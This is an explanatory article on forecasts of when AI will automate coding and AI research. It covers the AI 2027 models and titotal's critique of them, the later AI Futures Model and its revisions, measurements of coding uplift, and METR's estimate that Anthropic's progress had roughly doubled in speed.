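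Its last step shortens the whole period to account for AI's help with research. A multiplier for the speed of algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 and rises as progress accumulates, until it reaches a much higher value at the SC. On the first day, researchers make about 1.1 days' worth of algorithmic progress. This raises the multiplier very slightly for the second day, and the gains compound. The forecasters assumed AI would not speed up growth in computing power, so they averaged the multiplier with a constant 1 for that growth. They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions, and both forecasters got a median of 2027.

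They preferred the other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It first estimates when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench. From that date it extends the time horizon as before, but only until AI can reliably do month-long coding tasks with clear instructions and ready-made tests. It then adds the time needed to cross a series of gaps between such tasks and the full job, including larger and more complex codebases, work without ready-made feedback, and lower cost and higher speed. Their central estimates for the gaps add up to 24.5 months, compared with about 18 for the horizon step. Finally, it applies the same kind of research speed-up.

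Lifland's median for the SC from this model was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, using their own estimates in the same framework, got 2032. Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030, later than his model's, because he thought the models left out several causes of delay.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long examination of the models and their code, mainly criticizing the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits into 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at 45 months, whatever its starting length, and the formula returns meaningless numbers after that.

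A Reddit user had already shown how this affects the forecast by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The most likely date for the SC was still the middle of 2026. With the central inputs and no research speed-up, the superexponential curve takes about 37 months to get from 15 minutes to ten working years, and about 45 months if it starts from 15 nanoseconds. Evidence about what AI can do today therefore has almost no influence on the runs that use this curve. The median across all runs did move, to 2035, presumably because the other runs responded normally.

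Lifland and Jurkovic offered several reasons why the curve might still be right. One was that growth had recently sped up. Another was that an AI that outdoes humans at everything might have no limit on the length of tasks it can complete. They did not fully endorse this argument, because METR grades AI on its absolute success rate and even an excellent worker fails more often on longer tasks. Their most interesting argument was that someone who can handle a week-long project may need few new skills to handle a year-long one. They therefore guessed that going from a week to a year was about half as hard as going from an hour to a week.

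titotal doubted this. An amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials, while a year-long project calls for experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Nobody had any measurements to decide the matter.

Another of their arguments actually supported the opposite conclusion. They had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training, about one month for Grok 3 against a rumoured seven for GPT-4. If an older model was ready long before its release, more time passed between it and a newer model than the release dates suggest, so real progress was slower.

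The models also fitted the past badly. titotal extrapolated their research speed-up backwards and found that it implied AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI over that period was 3% to 30%. Readers could easily miss that this speed-up made even the runs labelled "exponential" accelerate. With the speed-up included, the central superexponential curve did not match METR's earlier data at all.

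Even a good fit would have proved little. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's roughly eleven data points, and they fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible rationale, gave dates ranging from mid-2026 to never for when the horizon would meet Jurkovic's or Lifland's requirement.

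Many of the inputs were guesses, yet the models used fixed values for some of the most important ones, including 15 minutes for the starting horizon and 10% for the shrinking of the doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, with a ceiling they chose themselves, but the simulation did not use the result. Instead, each of them entered a range of dates by hand. The curve put the milestone between early 2026 and early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called the write-up false on this point. titotal withdrew that word because a table listed the ranges, but still found the write-up misleading.

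A graph that Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had shared widely also had problems. It showed a steep curve that closely fit METR's data, and Alexander called it AI 2027's prediction, but none of AI 2027's forecasting models had produced the curve. In its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, while the forecasting models used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15. People who saw new AI models land on the curve could think this confirmed the forecast.

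### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent a typical run of the model and apologised for it. They dropped the argument about release dates, promised to explain that the "exponential" runs also accelerate, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model.

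They disagreed that a forecaster should leave out whatever lacks data, because they thought that ignoring AI's effect on research was also an assumption, and a worse one. They defended choosing a ceiling for RE-Bench by hand, since an automatic fit put the maximum at about 0.5 when METR's own reference solutions scored 1.0. Lifland granted that the exact formula for the superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but he thought the argument for such a curve grew stronger as tasks got longer. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed to him much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He added that someone who rejected this kind of acceleration entirely should still give the SC more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

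This is a reasonable defence of making the model, but a weaker one of how the group presented it. Lifland admitted that the group had not stated prominently how much the timelines forecast relied on judgement. He hesitated to add a warning because readers might then dismiss the forecast altogether. Judgement can be useful, particularly from people with good track records, but readers weigh it differently from a trend in data, so they need to know which they are getting.

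By then Lifland had a revised version, with medians of 2029 for the time horizon extension method and 2030 for the benchmarks and gaps method, each about two years later than before. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still roughly 25% to 40%, so the revised forecast still supported the central claim of *AI 2027*, that 2027 was a serious possibility.

titotal's post did not cause that two-year shift, since Lifland had made the new version before the post appeared. The shift seems to have come mostly from a more elaborate treatment of research speed-ups. titotal had found that Lifland's original median for benchmarks and gaps would have been four years later without any speed-up, so changes to this part could easily move the date by two. The new version also treated the 10% figure as uncertain, which titotal welcomed. It gave about a 90% chance that growth would become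 superexponential eventually, often after a delay, and titotal saw no better grounds for this than before.

Lifland first replied that the critique would not move the medians significantly, then edited his reply to say that it plausibly would. That July he moved his AGI median to a later date, partly because of corrections to the model. The fixes to the graph and the labels did not change the dates.

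Neither side's curve has matched later results. The shared graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter on tdo's post pointed out, but Claude Opus 4.6 had reached only about one hour in February 2026. Even the models' central curves, before any research speed-up, put it at 95 to 115 minutes by then. titotal remarked in early 2026 that METR's plain exponential had held up better. But the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper has since proved much too slow. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, it would give a 50% horizon of about 6 hours in September 2026, whereas GPT-6 Astra's was about a working week.

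A constant doubling time of 3.6 months, chosen with hindsight, gives a horizon of about 34 hours for that September. The superexponential curve of 2025, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and no research speed-up, gives about 31 hours. Both are close to a 40-hour week, and the change of task suite makes the difference between them meaningless. By February 2028, however, the constant rate gives a horizon of about half a working year, while the superexponential curve gives about twenty working years.

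## How does the authors' newer model work, and why did it first give later dates?

The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, simulates research at a leading AI company. It starts with the company's computing power and staff, calculates how much its AI improves, and then includes the effect of the better AI on the speed of research. The 2025 models instead extended the trend in task lengths over time. The new model's authors still used METR's time horizons, but only to estimate how capable an AI must be to take over coding. Changing the method moved their model's date for full coding automation 3 to 5 years later.

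### How research turns into better AI

The simulated company divides its computing power in fixed shares among training new models, running experiments and running AI coders. Its computing power and human workforce both grow quickly at first and then more slowly, because the authors expect limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment.

The model measures AI's ability by effective compute:

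effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a company trains with ten times as much computing power and its methods have become five times as efficient, effective compute has grown fiftyfold. Research raises the second factor according to a formula from the economics of innovation:

yearly growth of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Research effort is the number of experiments the company runs, multiplied by its research taste. Running more experiments takes both coding and computing power, and neither is a good substitute for the other. A company that added a million coders but no chips would soon have more experiments ready than it could run.

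### The three stages

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and human coders move to the tasks AI can't yet do. The authors set the curve to level off at 105% rather than 100%, because otherwise a few tasks would always remain for people.

If AI did half of all coding tasks instantly, people could put twice as much effort into the other half, and with the model's default settings the company would have about 2.8 times as much coding labour. But ten coders working together don't finish a project ten times sooner, so the model takes roughly the square root, which is equivalent to the original coders working 1.7 times as fast. Research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because experiments still need computing power. How much less is very uncertain. For a company with unlimited coding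 labour, the authors' 90% range for the speed of research runs from 2 to about 200 times today's.

The forecasters also need to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Earlier researchers used the human brain to answer a similar question. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train something comparable to a brain, and got a median of 2050 for transformative AI. The AI Futures Project instead extends METR's time horizons to the length its forecasters think an Automated Coder would need.

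In the second stage, AI catches up on research taste. The authors assume that a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, which helps little, but the gains grow as it overtakes better ones. The stage ends when AI matches the best researchers, which is the test for a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the model run with Kokotajlo's December settings, AI matches the taste of a median AI company researcher around May 2030, when it is also making coding about ten times faster.

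The third stage is the intelligence explosion. By now more coding labour adds little, so the outcome depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute is m. If nothing else improved, each doubling of taste would take 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. Lifland's central values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m give a ratio of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and the explosion slows unless the company keeps adding chips. In 38% of his simulations the ratio was below 1, and progress kept accelerating.

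### Where the extra years came from

With every input at its central value, Lifland's 2025 time horizon model gave January 2027 as the date for the Superhuman Coder if growth in time horizons was superexponential. The new model gave December 2031. AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up of research by AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
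| Revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The lower end of the 3-to-5-year range comes from comparing the new date with the old model's plain exponential version, which gave September 2028.

The biggest change corrected an assumption the authors hadn't noticed they were making. In the 2025 model, an AI that doubled the output of researchers would have doubled the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as it kept working. In the newer formula, doubling research effort also doubles growth at first, but the company then uses up the easier ideas sooner and growth drifts back towards its old rate. With β at 0.315, software efficiency eventually becomes about nine times higher than it would have been. If efficiency normally grows fivefold a year,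 that is a one-time gain of about 16 months, whereas the old model would have kept adding to the lead every year.

The 2025 model also overestimated the speed-up from AIs less capable than the Superhuman Coder. In the model, an AI halfway to that level provided half of the final speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale, and a bug raised the intermediate values further. The authors attributed about half of the overestimate to the bug and the rest to an optimistic choice of method.

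Only about 0.6 years of the five-year shift came from AI doing worse than expected on METR's 80% time horizons. The authors noted that they had not counted Claude Opus 4.5's good result at 50%. So anyone who took the later dates in January 2026 as a sign that AI progress had stalled was mostly reacting to a corrected formula. The correction also gives some reason to doubt the method, since a model that many people had cited was years off for reasons that had little to do with AI.

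### What the forecasters change by hand

None of the forecasters simply adopts the model's output. In December, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. He expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes, and he thought a shortage of good training data might slow progress more than it allowed. He was also glad he had made a similar adjustment to the 2025 model's date for the Superhuman Coder. But no superhuman coder had arrived yet, so he was judging that earlier adjustment against another forecast rather than an actual date.

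In AI Futures Project's January clarification, he moved TED-AI in the opposite direction, and the two adjustments together shortened the gap between the Automated Coder and TED-AI by about three years. The model's medians for the two were about five and a half years apart, while his own were about two and a half years apart. He gave two reasons: the model leaves out effects on chips and the wider economy, and he expected a company with vast amounts of AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments. These reasons are sensible, but neither is backed by a measurement showing that the adjustment should be three years.

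Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides. He felt intuitively that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He mostly deferred to the model anyway, though he trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines. He also gave some weight to private information that pointed to earlier dates.

He expected growth in time horizons to slow within a year or two. He thought it had sped up in 2024 because companies began putting much more computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts. They couldn't keep increasing that computing power at the same pace once it took up most of their training budget.

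### The April 2026 revisions

The slowdown had not happened by April. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's newer task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years of work to one.

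A plain exponential calculation shows roughly how much each change mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 63 minutes in February 2026. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, horizons would reach three working years, or 6,000 hours, in late 2031. A four-month doubling time moves that date to spring 2030. Reducing the requirement to one working year moves it only about six months earlier still. The full model gives earlier dates than this because it allows the doubling time to shrink.

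Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement in response to Opus 4.6, so this AI affected his forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through the lower requirement. He could defend this if Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than its horizon suggested. There was some evidence that it was, since Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached an annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. But a forecaster who adjusts his requirement this way should also be ready to raise it when an AI disappoints him.

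The bigger weakness was that the forecast depended heavily on the shape of the horizon curve. In December, Kokotajlo had tried a plain exponential without changing his other settings, and the forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. But with a four-month doubling time, the plain exponential gave 2030. He was also unsure whether an AI would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years to replace human coders.

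### A model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's original paper on time horizons, complained in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that one setting could move the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This setting controls how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to estimate it well. He built an alternative in about 15 hours, with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no time horizons.

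Kwa's model tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (H / E)^v)

E is effective compute, H is the level of E at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly further progress automates the rest. People do the remaining tasks, so automating a fraction f of tasks multiplies their labour by 1 / (1 − f), which is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. Kwa assumes that AI never automates every task, that it has no separate research taste, and that growth is never superexponential. He considers all three assumptions conservative.

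He put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. With f in the middle of that range and a middling value for v, effective compute must grow about two-million-fold before AI can do 99% of the tasks. He assumed that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, a hand calculation gives about 5.7 years, until September 2031. In the full simulation, automation speeds up research, but growth in staff and computing power slows after 2029 and ideas get harder to find. The simulation's median date is 2032.

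Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or somebody deliberately slowed it. His model doesn't justify a conclusion that strong, because he drew each input from a range with hard limits, which left out any value beyond them, and he called the values educated guesses. His result does support the narrower claim that a date in the early 2030s mostly requires computing power and software efficiency to keep growing at about their current rates for several more years, and doesn't require superexponential growth in time horizons or a sudden leap in research taste.

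### The August version: uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the authors had also come to consider time horizons a weak basis for forecasts. In that month's update by Lifland and colleagues, each forecaster chose how much weight to give time horizons and the two new anchors. All the forecasters relied most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Kokotajlo had wanted to rely on it since December but lacked the data.

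The other new anchor is revenue. The authors fitted a curve relating an AI company's annualized revenue to its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score. They guessed how much the leading company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, but they expected growth to slow and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

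At those rates, a tenfold error in the required revenue moves the date by 14 to 17 months, which is tolerable. A more basic problem is that a company can earn more without its AI getting better at coding, for example by raising its margins or using more of its chips to serve customers. The authors acknowledged this and tried to allow for it in their settings.

They also fixed an omission in the takeoff part of the model. Until then, a better training method improved the simulated company's AI immediately, but a real company would first have to train a new AI with it. Adding that training time makes very fast takeoffs less likely and lets the authors estimate what would happen if a government limited the computing power available for training.

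The August version was Halstead's first set of forecasts, and he too distrusted the model's output. With his settings, the model gave a 70% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%.

### The three-parameter version

The authors also published a version of the uplift method that anyone can work out with a calculator. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecaster subtracts 1 and assumes that the rest grows exponentially:

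months until AC = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the Automated Coder, with a doubling time of 5 months. The help from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If each doubling takes 3.5 months, the total falls to 15 months and the date moves to November 2027. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

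| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings to reach 20x | 5 months each | 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | April 2030 | March 2029 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x | 4.25 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The forecast date depends little on the level of uplift used to mark the arrival of the Automated Coder. In the full model, uplift at that point was typically 32x, but using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where forecasters couldn't agree whether the required horizon was a month or a century. But the date now depends heavily on today's uplift and how fast it is growing, and nobody has measured either well.

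### How fast are programmers really working?

The best experimental evidence comes from METR. In its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2x. The new recruits needed 4% less, or 1.04x. The margins of error are wide enough that AI might have made no difference to either group.

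METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Programmers who did something else while an AI agent worked also found it hard to say how long a task had taken them.

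At the other extreme, Anthropic's own staff reported an average uplift of about 4x in April 2026. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what such a number could mean in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A literal 4x uplift would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour. According to the post's full title, its author would "radically shorten my timelines" if that were true. But staff may be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, many of which might not have been worth doing by hand.

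Kokotajlo's 2x lies between the survey and the trial, and it fits the trial better than it first appears, because the second trial measured the tools of late 2025. If the gain above 1x doubled every five months, 1.2x in November 2025 would have become about 1.7x by August 2026. METR thought the true starting figure was probably higher, so 2x is plausible. But the same calculation turns 1.04x into only 1.14x, and engineers at AI companies may benefit more or less than open-source programmers.

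The growth rate is less certain. It comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which means the part above 1x doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues thought this was too fast to last, because Claude Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. They treated the seven months as about twelve and a half months of progress at the usual rate, which gave 3.5 months per doubling. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

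The authors argued that overestimates by employees wouldn't distort the growth rate unless the bias had been increasing. That holds if employees always inflate AI's help by the same factor. But if the early 1.25x was about right and the later 4x was really 2x, the help from AI grew only fourfold, the corrected doubling time is over six months, and the forecast for the Automated Coder moves to late 2028. An increasing bias is plausible, since people might well become overenthusiastic as their tools improve.

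Growth is slower in a broader survey that METR (2026) published in May. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. The gain above 1x therefore doubled about every seven months, a rate that would put the Automated Coder in early 2029. They expected only 2.5x by March 2027. If growth slowed that much and stayed at that rate, the date would be in late 2033. That later date deserves little weight, because value isn't the same as coding speed and people are often bad at forecasting exponential growth. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trials, gave the lowest answers of any group, which suggests that the other respondents overestimated AI's current effect.

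### Three methods, one answer

Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs to all three methods before working out the dates, so the methods' agreement made him slightly more confident.

The agreement between the three methods is only weak evidence, because they all feed into the same model, with the same assumptions about future chips, staff and the difficulty of finding new ideas. They differ only in how they set the level of ability that an Automated Coder needs. If computing power grows more slowly than the authors expect, all three dates will be too early.

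The same people also chose the inputs to all three. An experienced forecaster can tell without calculating that a doubling time of five months will give an early date and a doubling time of ten months a late one. The authors conceded that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

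If each method is typically wrong by two years and the errors are independent, averaging the three dates would reduce the typical error to about 14 months. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, which seems reasonable for methods that share so much, the typical error would still be about 22 months.

The forecasters' final dates are another reason for caution. In August all three had the same model and the same three anchors, but their medians for the Automated Coder still spanned more than two years. Part of that gap comes from adjustments they made by hand. The rest comes from the inputs, so a date that looks stable when one person switches methods can still move by a year or more when someone else chooses the inputs. Agreement between the anchors would be stronger evidence if people outside the group had set the inputs for each anchor separately, without knowing what the others had chosen.

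## Is AI already speeding up its own development enough to bring the date back to 2027?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters still had to rely on staff surveys and trials with outside programmers to estimate how much AI was helping with AI research. On 5 November, METR published an estimate from inside Anthropic, and within a week the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027. That forecast depends on how much AI has already sped up the research, and even more on whether the speedup will keep growing.

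### When the loop sustains itself

Better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI, in a loop called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The loop speeds up only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

One number, usually written r, describes that race. It is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips do twice as much research each month. If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research as the last, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling needs only 1.4 times as much research and takes about 30% less time. If r is 0.5, the next doubling needs four times as much research and takes twice as long. The table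 shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling, in months | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

If this number is above 1, progress accelerates with the same chips and no human help. AI still improves when the number is below 1, but more and more slowly unless the company adds chips.

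Doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort, because experiments still need chips. In December 2025, Lifland's central estimate of r was about 3.2, but he estimated that each doubling of software efficiency adds only about a quarter of a doubling to research effort, through better research taste. Multiplying the two gives a net return of about 0.8, and because this is below 1, the intelligence explosion slows in his central simulation. Both estimates are rough, and a modest increase in either would push the product above 1. Economists have begun to model this condition more formally, in work that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced in a July 2026 note for METR.

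A company can double its pace with AI without having a net return above 1, because research also speeds up as AI takes over more of the tasks. That speedup ends when no tasks are left to automate. SAR could also arrive in 2027 with a net return below 1, since chips, staff and the automated share of the work are all still growing. Whether the net return is above 1 matters more for what happens after SAR than for when SAR arrives.

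### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined the benchmark scores of unreleased models, the computing power used for training, headcount, and spending on AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free AI use, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

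METR had reasons to expect little acceleration. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, so a marked acceleration would need unusual growth in something else. METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company had made about two years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

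Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 extra years of progress per calendar year and other causes add 0.2. If the speed-up is only 1.3x, the low end of METR's range, the same share gives AI about 0.24 extra years.

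Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave far higher figures, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The answers came from informal Slack polls. METR treated them as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into answering and because individual speedups don't show how much faster the company as a whole works, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

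Both figures can be roughly right. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the whole job takes about half as long. But METR had reason to be wary. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing its small sample, framing and coarse questions. It had also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it.

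### How solid is the factor of two?

The estimate varies a lot with the choice of models and methods. The speed-up ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x across METR's alternative analyses, and it was 1.4x when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the lower figure: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

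If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is partly an illusion, because a low starting point makes later growth look steeper. Naam goes further in *The Real World vs the Graphs* and attributes much of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. A company that is behind can copy methods others have found, but it can't keep doing so once it leads. METR listed unusually low early growth as one reason its figure might be too high.

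The estimated speed-up also depends heavily on the newest models. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and continued at the same rate as before. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7x when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Adding newer internal models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, raised the estimate to 1.9x. Insiders do see an acceleration before the public can, but with so few new data points, chance could explain much of the increase.

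Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute, because Anthropic could also have hired more people, run more experiments or bought more data. Imas and Garicano's analysis leaves open how much AI contributed, so METR's 80% is still a judgement by people who had seen the internal figures.

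In an earlier analysis, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, judged that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain the jump to Mythos Preview. That fits the idea that AI's share has grown over time. In a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, only one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

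Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. thezvi takes this to mean that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That is possible, but METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were unsure how to combine them, so the evidence may not all point to a higher number.

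Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern about training methods, but a weaker reason for being vague about the overall size of the speed-up, on which Anthropic's record is poor.

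In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. The public wording was literally true, but few readers would have guessed from it that Anthropic's estimate was so close to 2.

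Statements from other companies suggest that Anthropic isn't a special case, though they don't provide a comparable measurement. The Random Archivist's *2027* reports that on 17 November OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was starting to get onto the "RSI treadmill". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up training and releases and that he expected more of this over the next year. Executives have commercial reasons to say such things, and OpenAI's rating of what its model can do doesn't measure how fast the company works.

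*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI published something more useful, a record of how the perplexity of its base models had changed, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. It changes smoothly and doesn't depend on test questions that models eventually master. But it misses most of what companies gain from later reinforcement learning, so it could check only part of METR's result.

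### From twice as fast to a superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave METR's study more weight than any other single source. They had expected the main trends to slow down, if anything, but the trends had sped up. According to thezvi's summary, they then extrapolated in several ways, all of which pointed to much faster progress soon.

By a rough calculation, doubling the pace of research would be enough to bring SAR back to 2027 in Kokotajlo's forecast but not in Lifland's. In August Kokotajlo expected SAR at the end of 2028, about 28 months away. If research ran twice as fast as he had assumed, SAR would arrive in 14 months, in October 2027. Lifland's median was around 2030. If that means the middle of the year, doubling the pace would move it to the middle of 2028, and research would have to run almost three times as fast as he had assumed to reach SAR by the end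 of 2027. Halving the remaining time exaggerates the effect, because both forecasts already included some help from AI.

The 2027 forecast therefore holds only if the speed-up keeps growing. The table shows how many months of progress at the old rate Anthropic would make between October 2026 and October 2027. It starts from METR's central figures, in which AI adds 0.8 times the old rate of progress and other causes add 0.2 times.

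| AI's contribution | Progress in 12 months |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 24 months |
| Doubles every 10 months | 29 months |
| Doubles every 5 months | 39 months |

In August, Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months for AI's help with coding. That is probably too fast for research as a whole, because faster coding leaves more experiments waiting for the same chips. However, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, having changed its mind several times as new information came in.

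Automation appears to be rising even faster on Anthropic's own measure. The company grades each part of its AI research from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of the research at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. By then about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. Todd extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

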